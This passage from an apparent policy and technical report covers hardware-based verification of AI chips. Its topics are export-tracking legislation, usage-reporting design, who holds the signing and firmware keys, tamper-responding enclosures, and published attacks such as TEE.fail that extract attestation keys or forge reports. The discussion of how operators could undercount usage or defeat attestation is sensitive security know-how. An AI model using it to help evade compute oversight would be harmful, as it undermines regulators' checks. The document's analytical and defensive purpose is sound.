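- timed messages to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that the department finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Only the timed messages require a response from the chip. The amendment calls the periodic statements "attestations", but a company makes them, without a signature from any chip. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so an exporter might comply with the law through inspections and paperwork alone.

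The amendment states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofencing mechanism (which would disable a chip outside a permitted area) or a location feature that needs physical changes to the hardware. This distinguishes the bill from proposals for chips that would stop working when a licence lapses. However, the amendment doesn't expressly forbid the department to adopt these features under its other powers.

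Several provisions would be useful to a regulator of chip usage. The department could record each exported chip's location and current user, in effect creating a chip registry for exports. It could also require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. Within two years, it would have to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale. But the text excludes chips inside the United States, so a company that trained a model there would have nothing to report.

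Chipmakers opposed the bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) report in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* that the bill could bring Nvidia new compliance costs and reporting obligations.

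Supporters replied that smuggling was too serious to leave to existing controls. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and helped introduce the House bill, pointed to the Justice Department's case against three people accused of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

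That reply explains why Congress might want tracking but doesn't show that tracking works. Huizenga's text answers the technical objection more directly, by requiring only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect and accepting inspections as an alternative. Nvidia's own announcement has since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. The complaint that it is untested is still reasonable, because no published trial appears to have tested the system against a smuggler trying to defeat it.

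By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include it in the final defence bill. Eastland's unnamed sources described the changes to the text as minimal. The House had passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, but both chambers must approve the final compromise before the president can sign it, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* explains. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century, so this one will probably pass too.

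### From location to usage

Fleet Intelligence already does much of the routine work that usage reporting would need. Its agent reads utilisation on each enrolled GPU and can send the figures to a service outside the data centre. If the 100,000 GPUs were all H100s running at half their peak speed, they would do about 3 × 10^25 operations a week and pass the European threshold in a little over two days. A regulator could use the utilisation figures to make a rough estimate of total operations, but the estimate would be too high for some workloads because utilisation measures how long a GPU is busy, not how much arithmetic it does.

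The daily integrity check also shows that GPUs can routinely produce signed evidence and that a central service can check it. Nvidia would still have to add a protected counter and signing path to turn the readings into usage reports, which is the harder engineering problem.

Physical limits are also less useful for checking usage than for checking location. A distant chip would have to reply faster than light to appear to be near Singapore, so the verifier can reject a false claim that it is there without trusting the operator. Understating how much work a chip has done breaks no physical law, so the verifier needs other evidence to reject that claim.

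If a chip never answers a landmark server, its owner has not shown that the chip is where they promised, so they have a reason to keep it connected. A missing usage report, by contrast, benefits the operator unless the rules treat its absence as a problem in itself.

Export policy may nevertheless create demand for usage data. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them, and the chips would pass every location check. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced rules on remote access meant to stop restricted companies from doing this. To enforce them, officials would need to know who was using the chips and for how much work, and a cloud provider's own records are the obvious source. Officials could compare those records with signed counts from the chips to check whether a large job had been left out.

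The neocloud requirement could provide the first serious test of these reports. Until recently, most customers who ran the agent did so by choice and had little reason to falsify its reports. Some of the companies that must now install it may be less willing. If inspectors count the GPUs at those companies' sites and publish how often the software's record was wrong, regulators will have their first measure of how accurate such reporting is when operators don't want to be monitored.

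## Who should issue and hold the keys

Nvidia designs the GPUs that some neoclouds must now report on, certifies the GPUs' keys, signs their firmware and runs the service that checks the evidence they produce. A regulator might not want to rely on one company for all of this, and a foreign buyer might be even more reluctant. A usage-reporting scheme would have at least four kinds of key, each giving its holder different powers, but proposals to move "the keys" elsewhere often treat them as a single thing.

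### What each key can do

The table shows what someone could do with only one of the keys.

| Key | Invent a chip | Make the meter lie | Read data | Cut a chip off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | No | Can sign false counts for one chip | Only by posing as that chip | No |
| Certificate authority's key | Yes | Not on a real chip | Only by posing as a genuine chip | Can get its reports rejected |
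| Firmware-signing key | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulator's acknowledgement key | No | No | No | Not on ordinary chips |

If chip 4471 signs usage reports with the same device key that proves its identity to customers, a thief who steals the key could pose as the chip. Customers who want to keep their work secret from the operator could then be tricked into sending data to the thief's machine. The thief could not simply read the chip's own data with the key, because a signing key doesn't decrypt anything. A maker can avoid the impersonation risk by giving each chip a separate key for usage reports.

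Anyone who held the certificate authority's key could create a fake chip by certifying a laptop's key as a chip's, or get a real chip's reports rejected by revoking its certificate.

The firmware-signing key is the most powerful of the four, because on a chip with secure boot its holder decides what the internal processors may run. The holder could sign firmware that undercounts usage, copies the customer's data or prevents the chip from starting, but would still need someone, normally the operator, to install it.

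The regulator would use its own key to sign a receipt for each report. The receipt would identify the chip and week the report covered and include a hash of the report. The operator could keep the receipt as proof in case the regulator lost the report or denied receiving it. Someone who stole the key could forge receipts, but the regulator could check them against its records. The key would be much more powerful if makers built chips that needed regular permission signed with it to keep running, as in the licensing schemes that O'Gara and colleagues describe.

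### Checking a report without the device key

A regulator never needs a device key, because checking a signature takes only the public key. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in RSA, an older signature scheme, with very small numbers. Suppose a chip's private key is 7, its public key is 3, and both keys work with remainders after division by 33. The chip reduces its report to a short fingerprint, which here is the number 4. To sign, it calculates

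4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16.

The signature is 16. The regulator raises it to the power of the public key:

16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4.

This matches the fingerprint that the regulator calculates from the report, so the signature is valid. If the operator had changed the report so that its fingerprint was 5, the two numbers would differ. The regulator used only 3 and 33, which anyone may know. With numbers this small, anyone could split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out that the private key is 7. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows a practical way to split with ordinary computers.

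Holding copies of the device keys would weaken the regulator's position. Anyone who broke into its database could forge reports from every chip. An operator accused of exceeding a limit could also claim that the regulator had signed the incriminating report itself, and the regulator would have no cryptographic way to prove otherwise.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones and other communications equipment. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, a retrospective by the cryptographer Matt Blaze, explains how it gave the government access to encrypted calls. Each chip had a Unit Key, and the government kept a copy "in escrow". Before two chips could communicate, they exchanged a data field containing the key for that conversation, encrypted with the Unit Key. An agency that had recorded the call could use the escrowed key to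 decrypt the conversation key, and then the call.

To guard against abuse, the government split each Unit Key between two escrow agents, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury, so that neither could decrypt a call alone. The standard was also voluntary.

According to Crypto Museum, only one telephone encryptor ever used the Clipper chip, and Blaze found a major design flaw in the system in 1994. The flaw let a user who altered the software keep the encryption but disable the government's access. NIST eventually retired the standard as obsolete, as *The US government bids adieu to Clipper Chip* reports.

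It is unclear whether government custody of the keys caused US key escrow to fail. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four explanations for its end: the spread of cryptographic knowledge among the public, legal challenges to encryption rules, conflict over domestic legislation, and companies' fear that escrow would limit their growth abroad. It adds that researchers have done little to establish how much each mattered.

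A regulator can check the signatures on usage reports without holding a secret key, whereas the US government needed one to read messages encrypted with Clipper. A scheme that keeps device keys inside the chips therefore avoids the feature people most disliked about Clipper.

Two other problems from that case still apply. Both escrow agents belonged to the same government, so splitting the keys did little to reassure anyone who distrusted that government. Users who owned the hardware could also disable the function the government wanted without losing the one they wanted. An AI operator would have the same reason to stop its chips from reporting while keeping them running.

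### Custody by the maker

If device keys stay in the chips, the dispute is over who should hold the certificate authority's key and the firmware-signing key. Chipmakers normally hold both today, for good reasons. The maker knows the hardware best, and it can write, test and sign a fix for a bug that makes the counter wrong without asking anyone's permission. It also has a reputation to protect, since a company caught signing harmful firmware would probably lose customers everywhere.

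But the maker earns its money from the operators it would help monitor, and could be tempted to do a large customer a favour. A public log of certificates, along with the regulator's own chip registry and list of approved firmware, would make such favours harder to hide.

These checks are much less useful against the maker's home government, which might order the company to sign firmware with a hidden function. The firmware would look like a routine update. Someone would have to examine the code to find the function, and makers rarely let outsiders do that.

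### Custody by a national regulator

A regulator does not sell chips, and in many countries it answers to courts and a legislature. If it issued the certificates, it would also know how many existed, which would make a false one harder to hide.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much access to information about chips, and too much power to restrict their use, could overreach and hinder legitimate business. A regulator with the authority's key could refuse to certify the chips of a company it disliked, or invent chips and attribute their usage to that company. A regulator with the firmware-signing key could read the data of every operator that installed its updates. The best answer is to give the regulator control of certificates but not sole control of firmware, and to let operators challenge its decisions in court. Court challenges would help domestic companies more than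 foreign ones, which may distrust the courts as well as the regulator.

The European Union already has governments certify the keys of digital tachographs, which record how long lorry and bus drivers have been driving and resting. A haulage company that breaks the limits on driving time may want to falsify the readings to show fewer hours, much as an AI operator might want its chips to report fewer operations.

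The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) sets out three levels of keys:

| Level | Who is responsible | What the key does |
|---|---|---|
| European | An authority under the European Commission | Certifies each member state's key |
| National | An authority in each member state | Certifies the keys in tachographs and tachograph cards |
| Equipment | Each tachograph or card has its own key | Signs data and proves identity |

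*Appendix 11* of the tachograph rules allows equipment makers, firms that personalise the equipment, or national authorities to handle the tasks at the lowest level. A maker can therefore put keys into its own products, but it needs a certificate that leads back to a public authority. The authorities must keep records of all the keys they certify, and the national records must identify the equipment each key is for, so in effect they are also a device registry.

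Member states set their own rules under supervision. Finland's national policy, Traficom's *Digital Tachograph G2 FIN Certificate Policy* (2024), records that the European Authority approved a version of it in April 2019. The European Authority must also create separate test keys so that companies can check whether their equipment works together without using live keys.

The tachograph is a better precedent for usage reporting than Clipper, because its keys protect a measurement made by a device that the monitored company controls. It also shows that a device's maker doesn't have to be the root authority. A European root authority could certify Nvidia's authority as long as it passed regular audits, and withdraw the certificate if it failed one. Nvidia could keep its existing factory process.

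A system for AI chips should not copy every feature, however. *Appendix 11* has each device use one key pair for authentication, signatures and encryption, so a thief could do more with a stolen key than with one used only for signing. The key hierarchy also doesn't control the device's software, which is left to other rules. Rival states also lack the shared laws and court that EU members already have for settling disputes.

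### Custody by an international body

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that to trust a device like flexHEG, the proposed guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure, countries would eventually need an international body or forum to agree on the design, oversee production, and keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. If the body also held the signing keys, no single government could use them against another.

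Aarne and Petrie suggest that the body also assign finished devices to customers as randomly as possible, so that someone who sabotaged a batch of chips couldn't arrange to buy it. They also want someone other than the manufacturer to test the chips.

No such body exists. If one were created, its staff would come from countries with intelligence agencies, and a government might suspect that a rival had recruited the people who looked after the keys. Aarne and Petrie's safeguards include background checks, cameras and a representative of each major bloc at the factories. The body could guard its keys in similar ways. Aarne and Petrie expect the body to begin with a temporary standard based on existing technology, which would make it useful sooner.

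Those safeguards seem sensible for a factory, but they don't ensure the uninterrupted service that custody of keys requires. The body would have to certify new chips and approve firmware corrections all year round. If a political dispute stopped its work for three months, makers could not get new chips certified and operators could not install security updates.

### Signing together

The remaining option is to divide a key so that several organisations must cooperate to use it. Suppose the chip's maker, a national regulator, a foreign regulator, a testing laboratory and an association of operators share a certificate authority's key. Under a three-of-five rule, at least three of them must cooperate to sign a certificate.

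The mathematics relies on the fact that three points determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx², while two points do not. Suppose the secret key is 7. Someone picks two random numbers, 3 and 2, and forms

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².

The five holders receive f(1) = 12, f(2) = 21, f(3) = 34, f(4) = 51 and f(5) = 72. The key is f(0), which nobody receives. Holders 1, 2 and 3 could recover it by calculating

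3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7.

Holders 3, 4 and 5 would use different multipliers:

10 × 34 − 15 × 51 + 6 × 72 = 7.

The multipliers depend only on which holders take part, so they can be public. In practice, the numbers are remainders after division by a very large prime, so someone with two shares learns nothing about the key.

If the holders simply recovered the key whenever they needed it, the machine that did so would have the whole key and could keep it. A threshold signature avoids this. In one family of signature schemes, the signature is the private key multiplied by a value h that anyone can calculate from the text. Each holder can multiply its own share by h and publish the result. If h is 10, holders 1, 2 and 3 publish 120, 210 and 340, which combine to give

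3 × 120 − 3 × 210 + 340 = 70.

That equals 7 × 10, the signature the whole key would have produced, but no machine has assembled the key. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the key by dividing 70 by 10, so real schemes make h a point on an elliptic curve, where multiplying is easy but undoing the multiplication is impractical.

If one organisation chose the number 7 as the key and handed out the shares, it could keep a copy of it. To prevent this, each of the five holders can contribute a random curve. Each holder's share of the combined key is then the sum of its shares from all five curves, and no holder ever knows the key itself.

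The joint approval that Petrie and Aarne propose for flexHEG firmware is simpler because each organisation signs the update separately with its own key. The device accepts the update once it has counted enough valid signatures from different recognised organisations. The signatures show which organisations approved each update. This method also works with any signature scheme, including the quantum-resistant ones that Petrie and Aarne recommend, whereas a threshold version needs a design for each scheme. However, a threshold signature looks like an ordinary one, so a chip that can check only one signature could accept it without a hardware change.

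Sharing control greatly reduces the risk of theft. If each of the five holders has a 5% chance of having its share stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least three shares are stolen is about 0.12%. Independence is doubtful, though, because all five holders might store their shares in the same type of security module with the same flaw. Three allied governments might also cooperate without any theft.

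Joint control also makes it harder to get anything signed. If each of five holders is unavailable 10% of the time, requiring all five to sign will block a signature about 41% of the time. Requiring only three reduces this to about 0.9%, but three holders could still block a signature on purpose, perhaps to gain something in an unrelated dispute.

### Firmware needs the same control

If the five organisations control certificates jointly but the maker alone signs firmware, the maker could release a version that undercounts usage, and chips that installed it would still have genuine keys. If each new version needed a new certificate from the authority, as on Intel and AMD processors, the five could refuse to issue one. But an H100 certifies its own new key, so the five would have no chance to object.

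A verifier could still reject reports with that version's fingerprint. This protects the regulator from a false count, but it doesn't protect an operator from firmware that secretly copies the operator's data. To protect both, the chip must refuse to install an update that lacks enough signatures. Joint control of firmware isn't enough by itself, because a maker with sole control of certificates could certify a key on a laptop that runs no chip firmware.

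Each signer should also be able to read the source code, compile it and confirm that the result has the same fingerprint as the file the maker wants to release. Otherwise the signers would have to trust the maker's account of what they are signing. Makers treat this code as a trade secret, so having to show it to at least three outside organisations is probably the largest practical drawback of the arrangement.

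Delay is more serious when an update fixes a security flaw. If version 8 leaks device keys, a thief could collect them until the signers approve the fix in version 9. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a small majority might change a setting within an agreed range, while a change to the whole system would need a supermajority. An update that changes who must approve later updates should need the highest threshold. Otherwise, three of the five holders could vote to remove the other two.

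Aarne and Petrie consider stricter rules for international agreements, such as requiring consent from every approver or from a supermajority. They also consider making updates expire, so that nobody can stay on an old version indefinitely. Expiry would give more power to anyone with a veto, who could block a renewal and wait for the current update to expire. Aarne and Petrie therefore include a baseline set of rules for the device to fall back on.

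### A regulator and a domestic operator

How much of this is necessary depends on who distrusts whom. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but also fear discovery, and those who don't mind being discovered. A company operating under its own country's law usually has reason to fear discovery, because the regulator can inspect its sites and fine it.

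The maker could keep the certificate authority's key in this setting, provided the regulator runs its own verifier and registry. The regulator would need only a limited share of control over firmware. It would add a second signature after its experts or an independent laboratory had examined the code. A five-party arrangement would add delay without much benefit.

The European Commission, though, may be regulating an operator in Europe whose chips come from a maker in the United States. Its reporting rule would then depend partly on keys held abroad. The tachograph's structure would help with certificates, but the Commission would still have to negotiate with the maker for a say over firmware.

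### An exporter and a foreign buyer

A foreign buyer can't vote for the exporter's government and may not be able to sue it. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip it was selling to Chinese customers. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) reports that the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. The regulator also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator's statement did not identify a specific backdoor in the H20.

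Nvidia denied the suspicion the same week, telling the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control or access them remotely, according to Fortune (2025). In August it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which cites the Clipper chip as proof that built-in government access creates weaknesses that attackers can exploit. The reply likens a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia distinguishes a kill switch from optional monitoring software that customers run with their knowledge and consent.

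The reply concerns what the chips contain now, but a buyer may also worry about future updates. Nvidia could sign harmful firmware even for chips built without a backdoor, and the US government might one day order it to do so. Nvidia's point about consent has also become harder to defend since the company announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to run its monitoring software.

The suspicion's effect on sales is unclear. In January 2026, China restricted imports of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, to "necessary" and "special" cases such as university research. Experts variously attributed this to security concerns, support for domestic chipmakers and bargaining with Washington, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about two million H200s for that year, so they seem to have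 been less worried than their government, or more willing to accept the risk. By August 2026, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres had fallen almost to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The dispute is therefore weak evidence that foreign-held keys drive customers away. It is better evidence that a denial from the company holding the keys doesn't end suspicion, even when nobody has shown that a backdoor exists. American politicians also keep giving foreign officials new reasons for suspicion. Eastland reports that in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said any chip leaving the United States should be tagged with its destination country.

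Giving the buyer's side a say in approving firmware updates would address the worry more directly. A regulator or laboratory in the buyer's country could examine each update, and the chip would install it only if both that body and the chip's maker had signed it. The exporter's government would object that the buyer could then block a correction to a faulty counter, but the verifier could respond by announcing that it would stop accepting reports from the old version after 60 days. The buyer could still leave its chips unchanged, but it would then no longer meet its reporting duty.

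This would suit a buyer in a country like Malaysia better than one in China, where the two governments may not accept each other's laboratories.

### Rival states

Even a careful review of the code might not satisfy rival states. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think a detailed international review could resolve most such concerns, but that a sufficiently suspicious government might insist on a completely new design, with the parties justifying each choice to one another.

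A shared key could still work if rivals accepted the number of shares needed to sign. Suppose two rival blocs each hold two shares and a neutral country holds the fifth. If signing takes three shares, either bloc can sign with the neutral country's help, and the other bloc can't stop it. Requiring four shares would let each bloc block a signature by withholding both of its own. Rivals would probably insist on four and accept slower updates.

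Aarne and Petrie also describe a way for two blocs to avoid sharing the security processor's design or manufacture. Each bloc designs and makes its own processor to the same specification, and everything passes through both processors. In one variant, the device locks if their outputs differ. A country outside both blocs could also trust the result if it believed that the two would not collude. Security hardware might then add 10% to the cost of the chips instead of 5%, which Aarne and Petrie consider tolerable.

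Locking the device when its processors disagree allows sabotage, because one bloc could program its processor to disagree and shut down the other's chips. Usage reporting doesn't need locking. Each processor could keep its own count and sign it with a key certified by its own bloc. If one reported 3.0 × 10^20 operations for the week and the other 1.0 × 10^20, both governments would know that something was wrong, and the chip could keep working while inspectors investigated.

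Both processors would still sit inside an enclosure in one country's data centre, where that country's engineers could try to open it. Aarne and Petrie propose nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie don't recommend swapping the security processors in the same way, because a bloc could hide a flaw in them that let it restrict its rival's chips.

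## Protecting keys from an operator who owns the hardware

Each chip's private key is in the operator's building, no matter how carefully several organisations share control of the certificates and firmware. The operator's engineers can take the chip out and try to read the key.

Chipmakers designed today's trusted execution environments for cloud computing rather than for reporting to regulators. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that they separate three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, a processor maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. The customer fears the cloud company's software and staff, and perhaps other customers on the same machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, notes that the cloud company usually also houses the hardware. The protection therefore covers the company's control of the software but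 depends on the company not attacking the silicon.

Newer proposals built on this technology make the same assumption. *Kettle* (2026), a system for proving how a program was built, does not cover invasive attacks by the hardware's operator. *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes attestation for AI models, excludes physical attacks and GPU swapping.

Cloud customers can reasonably assume that an operator won't take its servers apart to read their data, because a company caught doing so would lose customers. In usage reporting, the regulator is checking the operator, who may gain from a false count. O'Gara and colleagues therefore share CNAS's doubts about how well existing trusted execution environments resist physical attack, particularly where nobody inspects the chips.

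### Three grades of adversary

The protection a chip needs depends on which of the three kinds of attacker mentioned earlier it faces. O'Gara and colleagues take these grades from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Grade | Behaviour | Example | What the defence must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and is very averse to discovery | A cloud company that finds the rules a nuisance | Make cheating cost more than complying |
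| Covertly adversarial | Spends heavily but still wants to avoid discovery | A developer secretly training above a limit | Leave evidence that an inspector will find |
| Openly adversarial | Spends very heavily and doesn't mind discovery | A state that has abandoned an agreement | Destroy the key before the attacker can use it |

Ansari sorts attackers by their resources. Commercial companies would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and software. Well-funded non-state groups could also attack selected chips with commercially available laboratory tools. States could edit a chip's circuits or reverse-engineer the whole design.

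The first of these tiers may underestimate what companies can do. Frontier AI developers each spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to O'Gara and colleagues, so they could easily afford the electron microscopes and ion-beam machines that engineers use to examine and alter chips. These tools are also getting cheaper. Fear of discovery probably restrains a large company more than the cost does.

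### Seals, meshes and erased keys

O'Gara and colleagues define several terms that people often use loosely. No relevant attacker has the ability or budget to tamper with a tamper-proof device. A tamper-resistant device, such as a safe, is too expensive for some attackers to tamper with, but not all. A tamper-evident device, such as the foil under the lid of a medicine bottle, doesn't prevent tampering but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply. A tamper-responding device detects the attempt and acts, for example by deleting its keys or, in the case of a cash box, by spraying dye over the banknotes.

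The simplest defence is to keep the key in a separate security module, a small circuit that only performs cryptographic operations. This gives other programs on the chip fewer ways to reach the key, and because the circuit is small, engineers may be able to prove mathematically that certain attacks on it are impossible. The counter and its path to the module still need their own protection.

The counter is vulnerable partly because the operator controls the power. Permanent memory is slow and wears out, so a chip can't save its count after every operation. If it saved the count once an hour, an operator could cut the power just before every save and keep almost an hour's work off the record each time. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a capacitor that stores enough energy for a last save when the power fails.

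A sensing mesh protects a larger volume. Petrie and Aarne describe a fine conductor that winds through the walls of an enclosure while a circuit monitors its resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts or disturbs the conductor changes the reading. Another approach fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in their reflections. Extra sensors can detect lasers, radiation, or unusual temperatures and voltages.

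In the flexHEG design described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the enclosure wipes the signing key and any other secrets on both the AI chip and the guarantee processor when a sensor detects tampering. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

Sensors need electricity, so an attacker might wait until someone unplugs the chip for shipping. A battery inside the enclosure can keep the sensors running. Alternatively, the enclosure wall can act as a physical unclonable function. The device measures the wall to derive a key, which it uses to decrypt the stored secrets. A hole in the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer derive the key, even if the attacker drilled the hole while the power was off.

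Petrie and Aarne note that deriving this key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. A device would therefore use the wall to unlock its secrets at start-up and then switch to active sensing. An attacker must also be unable to reach the wires that carry the key without breaking the wall. The designer has to correct for small changes caused by heat and age without also correcting for those caused by a small hole.

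A chip can still compute after its key is erased, just as it can after its key is revoked. An operator who wanted to stop a chip from reporting could therefore set off the alarm on purpose and call it an accident. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any chip whose signal doesn't arrive. Destroying the chip along with the key would remove the operator's incentive, but it would make a false alarm very expensive.

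Some products already offer strong enclosures. Petrie and Aarne found four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although researchers have broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate the cost per device.

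### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Most published research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. But an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and the heat has to pass through the protective enclosure. If the enclosure sits between the chip and its cooling plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds the cooling plate too, it needs openings for air or liquid, and an attacker might use those openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the air openings with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, and monitoring the foam's shape by radio.

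AI chips also break down. If each chip has a probability p of needing a repair in a given year, an enclosure with n chips will need opening with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each chip has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 34% in a server with eight chips and 98% in a rack with 72. Small enclosures are therefore easier to maintain, but each must fit closely around a particular chip, so they take longer to design. A large enclosure could contain spare chips and stay shut when a few failed. Petrie and Aarne expect spares to work better in racks where every chip connects through central switches than in Google's grid layout, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

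Their rough guess is that a cost increase of 1–2% would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require the hardware, and 20% if leaders are strongly committed to it.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than the enclosures' purchase price. Suppose each enclosure raises a false alarm once in ten years, which would be excellent for a single device. An operator with 10,000 enclosures would get 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. If each false alarm erased a key, about 80 chips would become unable to sign reports during a month-long training run, until somebody inspected them and gave them new keys. To reduce the rate to one false alarm a year across the site, each enclosure would have to average 10,000 years between false alarms.

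The designer could require two different sensors to agree before the device erases its key, but Petrie and Aarne want each sensor to be able to trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't succeed by disabling one of them. As a compromise, the first sensor could suspend signing and report the problem, and the second could trigger the erasure. An attacker who silenced the second sensor would still have to explain the first one's alarm.

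### The keys extracted in 2025

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had extracted attestation keys from current server processors with equipment costing under $1,000, which undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation. Earlier research had estimated that the equipment for this type of attack cost around $170,000. A regulator who relied on that estimate, expecting the expense to deter all but the best-funded attackers, would have overestimated the equipment cost by a factor of about 170.

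Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to withstand attacks that require physical access, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD had no plans to provide a fix and that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research. The companies' position is consistent with what they had told customers before, but it means they don't claim to protect against an operator who is willing to open its own servers.

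The stolen attestation keys belonged to Intel processors. On AMD's latest processors, the researchers extracted a signing key that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine. They didn't report extracting a key from any GPU.

Nvidia's attestation was affected because it depends on evidence from both the processor and the GPU, which Intel (2026) offers a service to check together. With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's evidence. They then presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads without protection while still passing the check.

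The consequences for usage reports depend on where the chip's count is signed. In one design discussed earlier, a monitoring program in the protected virtual machine reads the GPU's counters and signs the result. The 2025 attack defeats this design because an operator with the processor's key can pass off its own program as the approved one and use it to sign any number.

If the GPU counts its own operations and signs the total with its own device key, an operator can't use a stolen processor key to forge the report. Borrowing another machine's GPU doesn't help either, because the report identifies the GPU that signed it and the regulator counts each GPU once. The attack is a strong reason to put both the counter and the signing key on the AI chip.

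That doesn't show that a GPU's key would survive similar treatment. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes how a researcher with physical access to an older Nvidia data-centre chip changed settings that Nvidia had locked at the factory and intended to be permanent. Changing a setting is different from reading a secret key, and the chip's generation, the one before the H100, lacked an on-chip root of trust. But it is another case of an owner with physical access getting past one of Nvidia's locks.

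Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't fix its current processors with an update. They recommend checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in safe places. Either check adds evidence that attestation lacks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes proof of what software a machine is running from a verifiable statement about who controls the hardware and whether it is protected from tampering.

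A well-guarded data centre may be safe enough for a cloud customer, but a regulator needs the chips to be safe from the people who run it. The regulator would therefore have to base its list on its own inspections.

Developers may still want some of the same hardware to protect their models from theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to prevent such theft, calls for chips that protect a model even when someone physically attacks the chips. It also calls for strict control of who enters the building, but that wouldn't constrain an operator who controls that access.

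### One stolen key or a flaw in every chip

A stolen device key lets the operator forge reports for only that chip. In the earlier example, an operator with 10,000 chips had to hide the work of 2,000 of them to stay below the European threshold. If extracting each key took a technician two working days, extracting all 2,000 would take 4,000 working days, or about 18 years of one person's work, and each server opened would add to the risk of discovery.

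This limit holds only if the verifier checks which chip signed each report. With one stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false evidence on any machine. A verifier that checked only that the signature came from a genuine processor would accept the same key thousands of times. A registry that ties each key to one chip confines the damage to that chip.

A flaw that affects a whole model line is much worse, especially if an operator can exploit it through software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed such a flaw in April 2026. It let a cloud company forge attestation reports on AMD servers without touching the hardware, and the attack worked every time. The researchers confirmed the flaw on one generation of processors, and AMD also listed updates for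 the two previous generations. An operator could have used the same program on every affected server it owned.

In another case, in February 2025, Google found a weakness in AMD's signature checks that allowed altered low-level code to load, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk.

Recovering from the theft of a single key is fairly simple. The regulator stops accepting the chip's reports, asks the maker to revoke the chip's certificate, and lets the chip back into the scheme once it has been inspected and given a new key. The thief can't alter reports that the regulator already holds. But the regulator will rarely know when the key was stolen, so it has to doubt every report since the last inspection that found the chip intact.

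The chip's own counter can help settle those doubts. Suppose the operator used a stolen key to report 1.0 × 10^20 operations a week for chip 4471 over ten weeks, when the true figure was 3.0 × 10^20. An inspector who connects directly to the chip will find the counter 2.0 × 10^21 operations higher than the last reported total. To hide this, the operator would also have to alter a counter built only to increase, or keep the chip away from the inspector.

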